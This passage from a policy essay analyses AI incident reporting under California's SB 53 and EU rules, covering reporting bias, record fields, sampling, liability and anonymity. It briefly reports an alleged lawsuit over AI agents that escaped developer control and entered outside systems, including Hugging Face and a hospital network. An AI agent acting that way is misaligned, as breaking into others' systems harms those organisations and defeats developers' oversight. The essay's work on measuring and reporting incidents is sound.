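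A lawsuit provides the best available evidence of how much companies leave out when disclosure is voluntary. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80 (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). If so, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and not all of the 80 incidents were successful attacks. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

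The case concerns consumer protection and public nuisance, so it does not show whether OpenAI complied with SB 53. But it could help measure reporting bias. If investigators recorded the harm in each of the 80 incidents, an analyst could compare the 27 public ones with the rest and estimate how the chance of disclosure depends on severity. If most of the incidents did no measurable harm, the analyst could measure severity by the number of outside systems the agents entered.

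In September, two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI promised to disclose more in a framework that favours transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A low threshold for disclosure would help researchers, but the company can change a voluntary threshold at any time, and the resulting change in the number of reports could look like a trend in incidents.

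Compliance with California's reporting requirement will be hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, companies would have the strongest reason to report incidents that journalists might discover anyway, and the official record could share some of the bias in news coverage.

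Other industries show that the completeness of reporting can be measured. Wei and Heim (2025), a longer version of their earlier-cited paper, cites an estimate that American aviation reporting systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten other systems supplement the main one. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%. Cloud providers, business customers and insurers could provide a similar check on AI developers.

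### What a usable record would contain

SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, requires the first three. The fields for Article 73 depend on the reporting template. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft of that template. The table compares the text of Article 73 and SB 53 with what an analyst would need.

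| Field | Why an analyst needs it | Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, or a range | To estimate α | Not specified | Not specified |
| Number of people affected | To separate one large loss from many small ones | Not specified | Not specified |
| Exposure, such as tasks run | To calculate a rate | Not specified | Not specified |
| Rule for grouping events | To avoid splitting or merging incidents inconsistently | None | Refers to a "single incident" without defining it |
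| Later revisions | To replace early estimates of harm | A complete report must follow an incomplete one | Developer may amend its report |
| Reason for reporting | To analyse events with different thresholds separately | Not specified, though deadlines differ by type of harm | Required |

The most useful field in California's reports for judging severity is the reason for reporting, because it would let an analyst separate injuries from billion-dollar losses. The reports' main weakness is that developers may not revise them. Fifteen days after discovering an incident, a developer may know that an agent entered a hospital's network but not what the hospital will spend on repairs. If the developer never amends the report, the record will understate the largest losses, which often take longest to settle. Annual updates until the loss is final would fix this.

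Companies could report a range, such as "$1 million to $10 million", instead of an exact loss without making the data much less useful. If α is 1 and each range spans a factor of ten, 38 reports give about the same precision as 25 exact losses. If each range spans a factor of 100, it would take about 115 reports.

The grouping rule could be the one suggested earlier for database editors, where each affected organisation has its own entry and all entries for harm from the same model, update or attack share a reference number. Exposure could be reported in a regular return rather than in each incident report, as California's self-driving car companies do with their mileage.

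### Cost, liability and security

The main drawback of mandatory reporting is the number of reports. Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies already have at least 45 reporting requirements for cyber incidents, some of which duplicate one another. AI laboratories are reportedly examining tens of thousands of episodes, so a low reporting threshold could overwhelm both companies and regulators. One solution is to require companies to report every incident above the threshold and a random sample of those below it. A company with 20,000 minor episodes a year could report 1% of them, or 200. Because each episode has a known chance of selection, an analyst could estimate the total to within about 14%.

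Liability is harder to deal with. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians were more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. They also warn that companies that fear lawsuits may document less, which would harm both their own investigations and the official record. California's lawsuit relies partly on an incident count that OpenAI gave investigators, so other companies may now be more careful about what they count.

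American airlines must report certain accidents, and pilots and other staff can also send voluntary reports to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined a railway version, also run by NASA. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines did, because the developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

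Voluntary reports would also not solve the statistical problem, because their number depends on how willing people are to send them. They are most useful for discovering causes and near misses. For measuring the severity distribution, a better compromise might be to require a report of a few facts about the harm, which courts could not use as evidence. A separate investigation would follow without that protection.

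The severity distribution requires only the size of each loss, and publishing a loss band would not help an attacker break into a computer. The details of an attack can stay secret, and security is a strong reason to keep them secret, because other attackers could exploit the same flaw before engineers fix it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the AI companies' own arrangement, which lets members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats among themselves.

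Anonymity is harder to guarantee because only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could probably identify the developer behind a single billion-dollar incident. California could reduce this risk by combining several years of incidents in each band. A lower threshold would also put more incidents in each band, which would hide individual companies better and make the estimate of α more precise.
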